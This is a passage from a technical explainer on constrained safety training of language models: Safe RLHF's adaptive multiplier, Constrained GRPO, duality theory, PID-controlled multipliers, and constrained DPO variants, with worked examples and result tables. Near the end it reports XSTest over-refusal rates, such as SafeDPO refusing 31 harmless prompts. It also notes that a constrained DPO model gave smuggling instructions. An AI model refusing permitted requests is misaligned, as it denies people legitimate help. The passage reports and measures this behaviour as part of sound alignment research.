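The choice of weights also leaves gaps. The cost's share of the total weight is ν/(1 + ν), which ranges from 1% to 99% across the weights tested, and those extremes were unlikely to do well. Only ν = 1 and ν = 2 give the cost a share between 50% and 80%, and the best fixed weight could lie between 2 and 5, where the researchers tested no values. In theory, some fixed weight could do as well as the multiplier.

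Safe RLHF also requires choosing the threshold, the step size and the starting value of λ, and Dai and colleagues changed all three between rounds. A fair comparison would give both methods the same number of attempts to find good settings.

### Carrying the multiplier over to GRPO

PPO with a constraint needs value predictions for cost as well as reward, which takes a lot of compute for a large model. GRPO doesn't need these predictions. It subtracts the group's average score from each response's score, then divides by the group's standard deviation. This division causes problems when a multiplier is used to combine reward and cost.

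*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of combining reward and cost. A developer can combine them into one score and then normalise it, or normalise each separately and then combine the results.

Suppose a group has four responses. Each response's reward is 1 point above or below the group's average reward, and its cost is 4 points above or below the average cost. Reward and cost each have a weight of 0.5.

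| Response | Reward | Cost | Advantage if combined first | Advantage if normalised first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful, high cost | +1 | +4 | −0.73 | 0 |
| Helpful, low cost | +1 | −4 | +1.21 | +1 |
| Unhelpful, high cost | −1 | +4 | −1.21 | −1 |
| Unhelpful, low cost | −1 | −4 | +0.73 | 0 |

If the developer combines the reward and cost before normalising, training clearly raises the probability of an unhelpful response with a low cost and lowers that of a helpful one with a high cost. If she normalises each signal first, helpfulness and cost cancel out and neither probability changes. Girgis and colleagues show that combining first multiplies each normalised signal by its weight times its spread, divided by the spread of the combined score. In this example, the multipliers are 0.24 for the reward and 0.97 for the cost, although both weights were 0.5.

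This may not be a distortion, since a cost difference of 8 points should count for more than a reward difference of 2 points under the original formula. Combining first preserves that relationship within a group, whereas normalising first makes a point of cost count only a quarter as much as a point of reward. Girgis and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't exactly preserve the original objective, but they argue that λ controls training better with normalising first.

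If scores are normalised within a group after reward and cost are combined, λ cancels out completely when only the cost varies. Suppose eight attempts at a task all fail, and so have the same reward, but one also breaks a safety rule. The combined scores then differ only by λ times the cost, and their standard deviation is proportional to λ, so dividing by it removes λ. The attempt that broke the rule gets an advantage of −2.65 whether λ is 0.01 or 0.9. If the developer instead normalises reward and cost separately before applying λ, the advantage is about −0.03 when λ is 0.01 and −2.4 when it is 0.9.

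The multiplier λ falls when the policy's cost is below the limit. If the reward and cost are combined first, however, lowering λ may leave the push towards safety as strong as before.

Girgis and colleagues therefore normalise first. Their method, Constrained GRPO, also makes the weights on the reward and all the constraints add up to one, much as dividing by 1 + λ does in Safe RLHF. They use a cost of 1 for breaking a rule and 0 for keeping it, so a threshold of 0.01 means the policy may break the rule in 1% of attempts. The multiplier still responds to the actual rate of violations, and normalisation doesn't change what the limit means.

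They first tried both versions in a simulated ten-by-ten grid, where an agent has to reach a goal, avoid lava and keep its battery charged. Each safety rule had a violation limit of 1%. When they combined first, violations dropped almost to zero early in training and stayed there, even though the multipliers were small. When they normalised first, violation rates rose towards the limits, and results varied less over five runs. With fixed weights, combining first all but eliminated contact with lava at a weight of just 0.01, while normalising first let them vary the amount of contact gradually. Normalising first also got the agent to the goal more often.

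The next test used a 3-billion-parameter model that plans routes for a simulated car. The researchers required it to avoid causing collisions, stay on the drivable part of the road and go in the right direction, each in 99% of cases. The scores below range from 0 to 1 and combine compliance with these rules, progress and comfort. In the harder test, the car starts in a bad position and must recover.

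| Method | Standard scenes | Recovery scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.651 | 0.444 |
| Constrained GRPO, combined first | 0.743 | 0.436 |
| Constrained GRPO, normalised first | 0.774 | 0.516 |
| PPO with multipliers | 0.737 | 0.536 |

When the researchers combined before normalising, the weight on staying on the road rose almost to its maximum, but the car kept leaving the road too often in training while its progress score went up. Normalising first fixed this in training, but on the standard test scenes the car stayed on the road only 92.8% of the time, well short of 99%. PPO also did slightly better in the recovery scenes, so GRPO's savings may come with weaker performance.

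The experiment closest to chatbot training used school mathematics problems and Qwen2.5 models of three sizes. The reward favoured short answers, and the constraints required correct answers in a valid format. Girgis and colleagues set a lower accuracy target for the smaller models, because the constrained problem has no solution if the model can't reach the target.

| Model size | Accuracy target | Combined first | Normalised first | PPO with multipliers |
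|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 75% | 64.0% | 71.2% | 60.4% |
| 3 billion | 90% | 75.1% | 80.2% | 64.2% |
| 7 billion | 95% | 73.1% | 88.7% | 89.1% |

Normalising first was more accurate than combining first at every model size. The accuracy gap was widest for the largest model, where answers averaged about 120 tokens when combining first and about 257 when normalising first. The policy trained by combining first had learned to give shorter answers that were more often wrong, which the accuracy constraint should have prevented.

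Girgis and colleagues report that the models met their targets on the training problems, but none did on new problems. Even with the better method, the 3-billion-parameter model missed its target by almost ten percentage points. The researchers call the shift small, but missing a safety limit by that much would be a serious failure.

None of these tasks involved harmful text. The costs came from simple checks, such as whether the car had left the road, while a chatbot's costs usually come from a learned model that makes mistakes. *SafeDojo* (2026) applies the same separate normalisation to robots that follow spoken or written instructions. This suggests that the idea is useful beyond the original experiments, but whether it works for harmful text remains an open question.

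If the policy can't satisfy a constraint, that constraint's multiplier keeps growing. Because the weights in Constrained GRPO add up to one, this gradually reduces the weight on everything else. Girgis and colleagues warn that progress on the other constraints could stop. They suggest starting with loose thresholds and tightening them as the policy improves.

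## Is a changing penalty better than the right fixed one?

In theory, a changing penalty is no better than the right fixed one, provided that training includes a KL penalty. Each value of the penalty weight λ then has exactly one best policy, and for one value that policy also solves the constrained problem. A developer who knew this value could fix it from the start. Adjusting λ during training is a way to find it, but can also make training oscillate.

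### The best policy for a given λ

Take one prompt and hold λ fixed. Write s(y) for r(x, y) − λc(x, y), the reward minus the weighted cost. Training then maximises

Σ π(y | x) · [s(y) − β · log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))],

where the sum runs over all possible responses. Now define a new policy,

π_λ(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp((r(x, y) − λc(x, y)) / β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms gives s(y) = β · log(π_λ / π_ref) + β · log Z(x), an identity that *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* also uses to build its training loss. Substituting it into the sum cancels π_ref and leaves

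β · log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π_λ).

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The KL divergence is zero if π equals π_λ and positive otherwise, so π_λ is the only optimal policy.

### One number to find

The best λ is the solution to a much smaller problem. With the threshold τ included, the highest value that any policy can reach at a given λ is

D(λ) = β · E[log Z(x)] + λτ.

This is the dual function, which depends on a single number, while the policy has billions of parameters. D(λ) is an upper bound on the average reward minus the KL penalty for any policy within the limit. Such a policy has an average cost of at most τ, so the term λ(τ − E[c]) is never negative. The lowest upper bound is the most informative, so the task is to minimise D over λ ≥ 0.

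Strong duality means that the lowest upper bound given by any penalty weight λ equals the best value a policy within the limit can reach. It holds under Slater's condition, which requires that at least one policy meet the limit with some margin. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) show in *Alignment of Large Language Models with Constrained Learning* that the policy π_λ at the best λ is then the unique solution of the constrained problem.

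D is easy to minimise because it is convex, or bowl-shaped. Its curvature is never negative, since it equals the variance of the cost among responses to the same prompt, averaged over prompts and divided by β. Its slope is τ − E[c], so gradient descent raises λ when the average cost is above τ and lowers it when the average cost is below τ, as the additive rule does.

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, equally likely under the reference policy. A refusal has reward 0 and cost −2, a careful answer has reward 1 and cost −1, and a harmful answer has reward 2 and cost 3. Let β = 1 and τ = 0.

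| λ | Refusal | Careful | Harmful | Average cost | Average reward | D(λ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 24% | 67% | 1.57 | 1.58 | 1.31 |
| 0.346 | 24% | 45% | 31% | 0.00 | 1.07 | 1.04 |
| 0.5 | 31% | 51% | 19% | −0.56 | 0.88 | 1.08 |
| 1 | 49% | 49% | 2% | −1.39 | 0.54 | 1.62 |

D is lowest at λ ≈ 0.346, where the average cost reaches zero. The average reward there is 1.07 and the KL penalty is 0.04, so the policy's value is about 1.04, the same as D. The harmful answer still has a 31% probability, because the negative costs of the other two answers offset its cost in the average.

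Slater's condition holds in this example because a policy that always refuses has a cost of −2. If the threshold were also −2, only that policy would meet it. Every finite λ leaves the other answers some probability, so no finite λ would meet the threshold, and λ would grow forever.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes λ as a learned price of violating the constraint. At the solution, λ is also the rate at which the best achievable value rises as the limit is loosened. In the example, loosening the limit from 0 to 0.1 would raise that value by about 0.035, or 0.1 times λ.

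### Ties without the KL penalty

Without the KL penalty, no fixed weight singles out the best policy within the limit. In the same example, that policy gives the careful answer 75% of the time and the harmful one 25%, with an average reward of 1.25. At the corresponding λ of 0.25, both answers score 1.25 after the deduction for cost, so any mixture of the two is equally good, including a policy that always gives the harmful answer and has a cost of 3. With a slightly lower λ the harmful answer always scores higher, and with a slightly higher one the careful answer does.

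Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, makes this argument for constrained decision processes in general, using rock-paper-scissors as an analogy. If Bob picks each move a third of the time, Alice's average winnings are zero whatever she does, so Bob's strategy alone doesn't tell her how to play. But if she always plays rock, Bob can switch to paper. Only an even mixture protects her. Similarly, a solution to the constrained problem has to remain good even if someone is free to readjust λ. Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is enough for convex MDPs*, prove the related result that no reward function that stays fixed over time can express every problem in a class that includes constrained decision processes.

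Ties also affect how fast λ should move. Most convergence proofs update λ more slowly than the policy, but when Szepesvári simulated a problem with one state and two actions, only the slower variable settled. A slow λ reached its correct value while the policy kept jumping between extremes. The policy converged when it was updated more slowly than λ. A KL penalty removes the ties, so the best policy changes smoothly with λ and a slow λ can work.

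How smoothly the harmful answer's probability changes with λ depends on β. In the three-response example with β = 1, setting λ 0.05 too low raises that probability from 31% to 36%, and setting it 0.05 too high lowers it to 26%. With β = 0.1, the right λ is about 0.277 and gives a probability of 25%, but the same two errors change it to 71% and 4%. A fixed weight must therefore be set more precisely when the KL penalty is weak, and Dai and colleagues set β to 0.1 in all three rounds.

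### Why did Safe RLHF beat the fixed weights?

One possible reason is that Dai and colleagues tried only seven weights, with gaps between them. Such gaps matter more when β is small, as the three-response example shows.

The two methods may also have optimized different objectives. In Safe RLHF, the coefficient on the KL penalty is (1 + λ)β/2 relative to r − λc, so it grows with λ. If the fixed-weight runs used ordinary RLHF with the same β, their KL coefficient at a weight of 5 was β, while Safe RLHF's at λ = 5 would have been 3β. A fixed-weight policy could then have drifted much further from the reference policy than a Safe RLHF policy with the same balance between reward and cost.

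Training also stops before the policy is optimal. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) point out in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* that the pressure to raise costs changes as a policy learns to earn more reward. Even a run that starts at the ideal λ may need other values along the way, because each update improves the policy only partially. The right λ for a fully trained policy may be wrong for one that stops after three or four passes over the data. An adaptive multiplier responds to the cost of the policy that training has produced so far, an advantage that theory assuming perfect optimisation leaves out.

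The theory also assumes that the policy can take any set of probabilities, while a neural network can only approximate them. Zhang and colleagues measure this limitation with a number ν, the largest error the network needs to make when imitating any policy on any prompt. They prove that the gap between the lowest ceiling and the best value the network can achieve within the limit is at most

(M + β + Mλ) · ν,

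where M bounds the size of the rewards and costs, and λ is close to the ideal multiplier. With M = 3, β = 1 and λ = 0.35, as in the example, an error of 0.01 gives a gap of at most about 0.05. The best λ for the network can also differ from the ideal one, by an amount that shrinks only with the square root of ν. But the result assumes a network that can imitate every policy about equally well on every prompt, and nobody has measured ν for a real language model. This limitation also affects the changing multiplier, so it doesn't clearly explain the win.

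A finer search over fixed weights, with matching KL penalties, might have closed the gap.

### Why the updates oscillate

λ can change without oscillating. Suppose that in the three-response example, training finds the exact best policy after every change to λ. Starting from zero with a step size of 0.1, the additive rule gives 0.16, 0.24, 0.29 and 0.31, and approaches 0.346 without overshooting. Zhang and colleagues propose a similar method, which trains the policy as fully as possible for each λ before adjusting λ again. They report that it improved constraint satisfaction on Safe RLHF's preference data, but every adjustment requires another training run.

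Safe RLHF saves that expense by updating the policy only a little each time. The policy then lags behind λ, and λ lags behind the cost. A minimal example is a game in which one player chooses x to increase the product xy and the other chooses y to decrease it. With a step size of α, the updates are

x ← x + αy and y ← y − αx.

The solution is x = y = 0, but if both players move at the same time, each round multiplies their squared distance from it by 1 + α². With α = 0.1, they spiral outward and are 64% further away after 100 rounds. If the second player reacts to the new x instead of the old one, they circle the solution at roughly the same distance.

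The average of all the positions can still approach zero, because points on opposite sides of the circle cancel out. Classical guarantees for primal-dual methods cover this average, not the final position. They suit language models poorly, since developers release the last policy or a chosen checkpoint. Without the KL penalty, a run could spend a quarter of its time at "always harmful" and the rest at "always careful". Its average would solve the three-response example perfectly, but no single checkpoint would. To serve the average, developers would have to keep all the checkpoints and pick one at random for each response.

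The KL penalty damps this circling, as a toy problem from *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* illustrates. The problem has one prompt with two responses, and the constraint allows the more rewarding response at most 30% of the time. The reference policy already gives it 30%, so the best policy is the reference policy itself. With β = 0.05 and a step size of 0.6 for both updates, ordinary primal-dual training never settled.

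Close to the solution, the updates are approximately linear. If each update uses the other's previous value, they converge when the step size is below β/0.21, or about 0.24. (The 0.21 is 0.3 × 0.7, the rate at which the probability changes with its log-odds.) A smaller step or a stronger KL penalty would therefore have fixed the problem too, although smaller steps take longer and a stronger penalty keeps the policy closer to where it started.

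### Caps on the multiplier

The simplest way to limit overshooting is to cap λ. Under Slater's condition, a cap doesn't have to exclude the solution, because the best multiplier can't exceed

(2/ξ) · (R_max + β · log(1/p_min)).

Here ξ is the margin by which some policy satisfies the constraint, R_max bounds the scores, and p_min is the lowest probability the reference policy gives any response. For the three-response example, this cap comes to about 4.1, nearly twelve times the true value. For a language model it can be far larger, and a cap that loose would rarely have any effect. For example, if the least likely response has 100 tokens with a probability of one in a million each, the KL term alone adds 138 inside the brackets at β = 0.1.

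In practice, developers choose caps by experiment. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a study of simulated navigation and movement, tried eight fixed multipliers from 0.3 to 1,000. It set the cap at the highest value before the average return fell to 75% or less of the return with no penalty. The caps ranged from 1 to 30 across environments, and the average multiplier peaked at 25% to 46% of the cap.

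This brings back the search over fixed weights that the multiplier was supposed to replace. The search took less compute in that study because it reused trained models, whereas in RLHF each weight usually needs its own training run. A cap based on return can also be too low to enforce a strict limit, in which case the policy could stay over the limit indefinitely.

### Borrowing from control engineering

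Stooke and colleagues treat λ as a control signal and the cost limit as the target, much as a thermostat adjusts a heater's power to reach a set temperature. Ordinarily, λ is a running total of past errors, which engineers call integral control.

A PID controller adds a proportional term, which depends on the current error, and a derivative term, which depends on how fast the error is changing. With δ for the amount by which the cost exceeds the limit, the rule is

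λ = K_P · δ + K_I · (sum of all δ so far) + K_D · (change in δ),

with λ never below zero. The earlier trace had violations of +4, +1 and −3. With a starting value of 1 and all three coefficients at 0.1, the multiplier becomes:

| Violation | Integral only | Integral and proportional | All three terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| +4 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| +1 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| −3 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

The proportional term makes λ jump as soon as the cost rises and fall as the cost falls. Stooke and colleagues show mathematically that this damps oscillations, as extra friction does for a swinging pendulum. The term doesn't move the solution, because the error and its rate of change are both zero at that point. The derivative term responds to how fast the cost is changing, but it can make training unstable.

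In one Safety Gym task, a four-legged robot's costs oscillated throughout training with the ordinary multiplier, while PID control damped the oscillations and greatly reduced violations. The researchers also reported the best results on the benchmark at the time. For a language model, the main benefit is that the final policy is less likely to come from a bad point in the cycle.

The integral term can still cause trouble if the limit is strict and the starting policy is very unsafe, because large violations quickly add up. *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* (2022) replaces the sum with a weighted average that gives older violations less weight. If the policy is 10 points over the limit for 20 steps, the sum reaches 200. If the policy then stays 2 points under the limit, the sum takes 100 steps to return to zero. An average that moves 10% of the way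 towards each new value reaches 8.8 and returns to zero in about 16 steps.

However, an average that forgets past violations decays to zero after they stop, and λ decays with it, whereas a sum can hold λ at a positive value. If the constraint needs a positive λ, the policy has to settle slightly above the limit to sustain it. With K_P and K_I both at 0.1, holding λ at 0.346 requires a permanent violation of about 1.7. Larger coefficients reduce this violation but also make λ react more strongly to noise.

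Researchers have since proposed more elaborate remedies. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses a controller that estimates disturbances and compensates for them, with PID and the ordinary multiplier as special cases. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* modifies the objective itself and proves convergence to an optimal policy. Both methods were developed for control problems, not language models.

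### The optimistic method

The optimistic primal-dual method, published in February 2026, is designed for language models. Each round first predicts the next policy and the next λ. It then updates the policy using the predicted λ, and λ using the predicted policy, instead of using the previous ones. This counteracts the circling.

The main theorem assumes that some policy satisfies every constraint with room to spare, that all scores are bounded, and that the reference policy gives every response a probability of at least some p_min above zero. With suitable step sizes, the distance to the solution after t rounds is at most a constant times ρᵗ⁻¹, where ρ is below one. This distance includes both the KL divergence from the best policy to the current one and the squared error in λ. Unlike the classical guarantees, this one covers the final policy.

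The guarantee's usefulness depends on ρ. The bound halves every 69 rounds at ρ = 0.99, but only about every 6,900 rounds at ρ = 0.9999. The theorem also requires each round to find an exact optimum over all possible policies, which is impossible for a language model. For real networks, a second result guarantees only that training ends up in a neighbourhood of the solution. Its bound multiplies the approximation error in each round by a factor that approaches 2/(1 − ρ), or 200 at ρ = 0.99, so the neighbourhood could be large even if the errors are small.

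In the toy problem, the optimistic method converged at a step size of 0.6, where ordinary training had failed. The researchers then trained a reproduction of Alpaca-7B on about 27,000 prompts, using the reward and cost models from Safe RLHF. They chose large steps to make ordinary training unstable. The step size for λ was 0.5, at least 12 times what Dai and colleagues used, and the policy's learning rate was about five times theirs. The optimistic version met the safety constraint with competitive rewards, while the ordinary one became less safe by the end. On test prompts, the optimistic version also had better average scores for helpfulness and safety.

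The experiment tests only part of what the theorem describes, because the policy update was ordinary PPO and only the update to λ was optimistic. That update replaced the current gradient gₜ with 2gₜ − gₜ₋₁, which adds the latest change to the current value. Over many steps these changes add up to the current gradient, so the rule amounts to the integral and proportional terms of a PID controller with equal coefficients. With violations of +4, +1 and −3, applying it to the additive rule gives 1.8, 1.6 and 0.9, as in the table above. The researchers applied it to ln λ, but the principle is the same.

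The result is therefore better evidence for adding a proportional term than for the full optimistic method. The researchers also used the same reward and cost models for training and evaluation, so the scores don't show whether people would find the answers safer. And because they chose step sizes at which ordinary training fails, we don't know whether a developer who simply uses smaller steps would gain anything from the method.

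## Can the constraint be imposed without reinforcement learning?

Several methods impose the constraint without reinforcement learning, mostly by adapting DPO, which trains directly on preference pairs. They need much less computing power than Safe RLHF, but they learn only from the responses in their data.

Safe RLHF keeps six networks in memory: the policy, the reference policy, the reward and cost models, and a value model for each score. At 7 billion parameters each and two bytes per parameter, they take up about 84 gigabytes before training stores anything else. According to *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, Safe RLHF's final model needed eight 80-gigabyte GPUs, while most of that study's own experiments ran on one 96-gigabyte GPU. Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024) add in *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* that reinforcement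 learning is often unstable and that constraints complicate it further.

### From a reward to a ratio of probabilities

DPO takes the exact solution of the KL-penalised problem and rearranges it to give the reward:

r(x, y) = β · log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β · log Z(x).

Z(x) sums over every possible response, so nobody can compute it, but it cancels in the Bradley-Terry model, which uses only differences in reward. Let y⁺ be the response that annotators preferred and y⁻ the other one. For any baseline policy ρ, define

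G(π, ρ) = log(π(y⁺) / ρ(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻) / ρ(y⁻)).

G measures how much more the policy has raised the probability of y⁺ than of y⁻, compared with the baseline. The DPO loss for one pair is −log σ(β · G(π, π_ref)).

With a cost, the best policy for a given λ has the same form, but with r − λc in place of r. DPO would therefore need pairs ranked by r − λc, but the annotators ranked helpfulness and harmlessness separately. The earlier refusal has reward 0 and cost −1, and the dangerous answer has reward 2 and cost +1, so the dangerous answer scores higher on r − λc only when λ is below 1. The two separate rankings show that the dangerous answer is more helpful and more harmful, but they don't show the value of λ at which the refusal starts to score higher.

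### Searching over λ

In constrained DPO, Liu and colleagues create the missing labels by scoring every response in the dataset with existing reward and cost models, then relabeling each pair to prefer the response with the higher r − λc. They run ordinary DPO on the new labels, sample four responses to each of 1,000 prompts and measure the average cost. They raise λ if that cost is over the limit, lower it otherwise, and repeat. After 15 rounds, they keep the policy with the highest reward among those within the limit.

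Liu and colleagues prove that DPO on the new labels finds the best policy for the current λ if the dataset is large enough to determine r − λc exactly. Under Slater's condition, the search can then solve the constrained problem. However, the proof requires random labels, in which the higher-scoring response sometimes loses. To save computation, they always chose the higher-scoring response instead. A score difference of 0.01 then produces the same label as a difference of 10, so the policy no longer learns the size of the difference. A small change in λ may also have little effect, because a pair's label changes only when λ crosses the value at which the two responses score equally.

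They tested the method on Llama-2-7B with 15,000 pairs from BeaverTails and a cost limit of 0. λ settled near 0.4.

| Model | Average reward | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 1.78 | 10.63 |
| Ordinary DPO | 6.16 | 12.45 |
| Safe RLHF, first round | 0.39 | −11.64 |
| Constrained DPO, λ = 1 | 2.90 | −9.47 |
| Constrained DPO, λ = 0.4 | 4.26 | −0.58 |

Safe RLHF was far safer than the limit required and had lower reward as a result. But its model was trained from Alpaca-7B, so the comparison also reflects different starting models. The two scoring models that produced constrained DPO's labels also scored its answers.

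The costs at λ = 0.4 had a standard deviation of 16.7. If they followed a bell curve, about 49% of responses would be on the harmful side of zero. When asked how to smuggle goods across a border, the model with λ = 1 described how to import them legally, while the model with λ = 0.4, the "optimal" policy for this limit, gave instructions for smuggling.

### One objective after the other

SACPO, which Wachi and colleagues introduced in 2024, avoids combined labels by training in two stages. It relies on a way of splitting the best policy for a given λ:

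π_λ ∝ π_ref · exp(r/β) · exp(−λc/β) ∝ π_r · exp(−c / (β/λ)).

Here π_r is the policy that ordinary DPO learns from the helpfulness pairs. The expression on the right has the form of the standard solution, with π_r as the reference policy, −c as the reward and β/λ as the KL coefficient. A second run of DPO, on the harmlessness pairs, can therefore finish the job. If y⁺ is now the safer response, its loss is

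−log σ((β/λ) · G(π, π_r)).

SACPO needs two sets of rankings but no reward or cost model. It is a form of fixed weighting, because it needs the right λ in advance. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* points out that SACPO's guarantee depends on the distance between the chosen λ and the ideal one, and nothing in the method limits that distance. One released SACPO model used β/λ = 0.025, which means λ = 4 if β = 0.1.

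SACPO did about as well as Safe RLHF in one independent test. In *SafeDPO*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested 7-billion-parameter models on XSTest, with GPT-5.1 as the judge. The SACPO model fully or partly refused 2.4% of the harmless prompts and responded safely to 86% of the harmful ones. The figures for Safe RLHF were 3.2% and 84.5%.

### Solving for λ before training

One-shot dualisation, published by Huang and colleagues in 2024, finds λ before training the policy. The dual function from the previous section depends only on the reference policy and the scores, so the method only has to sample responses from the reference policy and weight each one by exp((r − λc)/β). The weighted average of their costs estimates the average cost of π_λ.

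In the earlier three-response example, with β = 1, the weights at λ = 0 are 1 for the refusal, 2.7 for the careful answer and 7.4 for the harmful one. These weights reproduce the average costs in the earlier table without any training. The developer can therefore find the right λ first and then run an ordinary alignment method once, with r − λc as the reward.

The estimate becomes unreliable when β is small. At β = 0.1, a response that scores one point higher than another gets about 22,000 times the weight, so a few samples that happen to score high can determine λ. Huang and colleagues' guarantee also assumes that the truly best policy meets the limit according to the learned cost model, which is hard to check.

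Another problem is that the λ found this way suits an ideal policy, while training produces an imperfect one. Zhang and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, therefore repeat the training after each change to λ, as in the method described earlier. They estimate the average cost from 64 responses to each of 600 prompts, and they require the average safety score to improve by at least b points over the reference policy.

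They compared the two approaches by training a reproduction of Alpaca-7B with DPO, using values of b from 3 to 9. One-shot dualisation tended to fall short of the low targets and overshoot the high ones. The repeated version came closer to the targets and produced more helpful models at the same level of safety.

Their theory doesn't predict this advantage. They prove that both approaches miss the best reward and safety by an amount that shrinks with √ν, where ν is the error the network makes when imitating an ideal policy. The bound for the repeated version also contains an extra factor that can make the bound worse.

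The training record for b = 9 suggests another explanation. Between the first and second iterations, the safety improvement rose from 5.4 to 11.3 points and the helpfulness improvement fell from 11.4 to 6.6. Yet λ stayed between about 0.81 and 0.84 throughout. Either the policy was extremely sensitive to λ or the extra training caused much of the change. After four iterations the safety improvement was 11.4, still well above the target of 9.

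### Adjusting λ without a reward model

Primal-dual DPO tries to keep SACPO's small number of models while also learning λ. Its starting point is the formula for π_λ, solved for the cost:

c(x, y) = (β/λ) · log(π_r(y | x) / π_λ(y | x)) + a term that depends only on the prompt.

Substituting this into the Bradley-Terry model for harm cancels the last term and gives a loss on the harmlessness pairs. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* includes π_ref in that loss, but π_ref appears twice with opposite signs and also cancels. This leaves −log σ((β/λ) · G(π, π_r)), which is SACPO's loss.

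The rule for λ is new. In the full algorithm, people judge whether sampled responses are safe, and the share of "harmful" votes gives the cost. λ then rises or falls as usual. Because collecting votes during training is expensive, the researchers tested two simpler versions. One fixes λ at 1, 2, 3 or 4. The other starts from the model with λ = 2 and updates λ with Safe RLHF's cost model, so it still needs a cost model.

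The researchers report that, with the same Alpaca-7B reproduction, the fixed version outperformed SACPO but not Safe RLHF's final model, and that adjusting λ for 20 steps improved it considerably. The advantage over SACPO can't come from the loss, as the two methods use even the same coefficient when β = 0.1 and λ = 4. It must come from details such as the learning rate or the starting weights.

The benefit of adjusting λ is also in doubt. At the threshold the researchers chose, the adaptive version scored −3.05 for harmlessness and −9.96 for helpfulness. In a separate table, the version with λ fixed at 3 scored 10.60 for harmlessness and 0.14 for helpfulness, using the same scoring models and test set. Unless the tables differ in some unstated way, fixed weighting did better on both measures. The adaptive version was also very sensitive to its threshold. Loosening it from 1.495 to 1.5 raised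 the helpfulness score from −9.96 to −4.26.

### Ruling out harmful responses

SafeDPO doesn't require finding λ. Kim and colleagues restore the per-response constraint that Dai and colleagues had replaced with a limit on average cost. They set the reward of every harmful response to minus infinity, so the best policy gives those responses zero probability and divides the probability among the safe responses by the standard formula. In the three-response example, the refusal gets 27% of the probability and the careful answer gets 73%. The average reward is 0.73, compared with 1.07 under the limit on average cost.

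The method needs helpfulness rankings and a safe-or-harmful label for each response, but no ranking of harm. It edits the pairs before training:

- If the more helpful response is safe, the pair stays as it is.
- If the more helpful response is harmful and the other is safe, the two swap places.
- If both responses are harmful, the pair is dropped.

Training then minimises −log σ(β · G(π, π_ref) − m). The margin m applies only to pairs with one safe and one harmful response, and pushes the model harder to separate the two. It doesn't change the ideal solution, which already requires an infinite gap on those pairs.

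Kim and colleagues prove that this loss has the same solution as the per-response problem. They assume that rewards are bounded, that the safety labels are correct, and that the reference policy gives safe responses at least some minimum probability for every prompt. Even under these assumptions, no finite amount of training reduces the probability of unsafe responses to zero. Dropping pairs is another weakness, because the dropped prompts are often those on which the model most needs a safe example. In the first round of Safe RLHF, both responses were harmful in 44% of pairs.

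The experiments used about 27,000 pairs. According to Safe RLHF's unified cost model, about 97% of the 7-billion-parameter model's responses were safe, and the figure stayed between 95.5% and 97.9% for models from 1.5 to 13 billion parameters. Five people also rated answers to 100 questions, on a scale on which higher is better:

| Model | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 0.430 | 0.868 |
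| Safe RLHF | 0.932 | 0.497 |
| SafeDPO | 0.943 | 0.499 |

SafeDPO matched Safe RLHF with a much simpler procedure, but people found both far less helpful than the starting model. GPT-4, however, rated SafeDPO the most helpful of all the methods, perhaps because GPT-4 gives safe answers credit for helpfulness.

On XSTest, SafeDPO responded safely to all 200 harmful prompts, while Safe RLHF failed on 31. But SafeDPO refused 31 of the 250 harmless prompts, compared with 8 for Safe RLHF. Swapping the pairs was essential to SafeDPO's performance on harmful prompts. When the researchers only removed pairs with a harmful preferred response, the model responded safely to 26.5% of those prompts.

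The primal-dual DPO paper found SafeDPO much weaker when reproducing it. The reproduction skipped SafeDPO's initial fine-tuning on the preference data, so it may not be a fair test of the full method.

### What fixed data leave out

DPO compares only the responses in its dataset. Suppose the three-response example has a dataset that compares the careful answer with the refusal but never includes the harmful answer. Consider two policies:

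| Policy | Refusal | Careful | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 24% | 45% | 31% |
| B | 2.4% | 4.5% | 93.1% |

Both policies have the same DPO loss because the ratio between the probabilities of the careful answer and the refusal is the same. In policy B, both probabilities have fallen tenfold and the harmful answer has gained what they lost, but this does not affect the loss. In reinforcement learning, policy B would produce the harmful answer almost every time, and the cost model would score it.

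Constrained DPO and Zhang and colleagues' method sample new responses when they update λ, so their cost estimates would rise, and λ would rise too. But the next round of DPO would still use the old pairs, and raising λ can't train the policy to avoid an answer that isn't in any of them.

The main theorem in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* shows that the lost reward and the excess cost are each at most a constant times a sum of error terms. One term shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of rounds, and others shrink as people judge more responses. The remaining terms measure the dataset's coverage, and are large if it rarely compares the kinds of responses that the trained policy or the ideal policy gives. The guarantee applies to a policy picked at random from all the rounds.

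The theorem is of little practical use for language. Its bound grows with the number of possible prompts and responses, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ responses of 100 tokens. The theorem treats each response as unrelated to every other, so its bound doesn't account for a neural network's ability to generalise from similar responses.

The same researchers propose collecting new pairs during training, with a bonus that steers the policy towards responses the data cover poorly. Their bound for this version does not depend on the coverage of the original dataset, but they tested only the versions without the bonus. Safe RLHF collects new labels between rounds for a similar reason. Collecting new data during training removes some of the savings that make DPO attractive.

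### Choosing among a frozen model's responses

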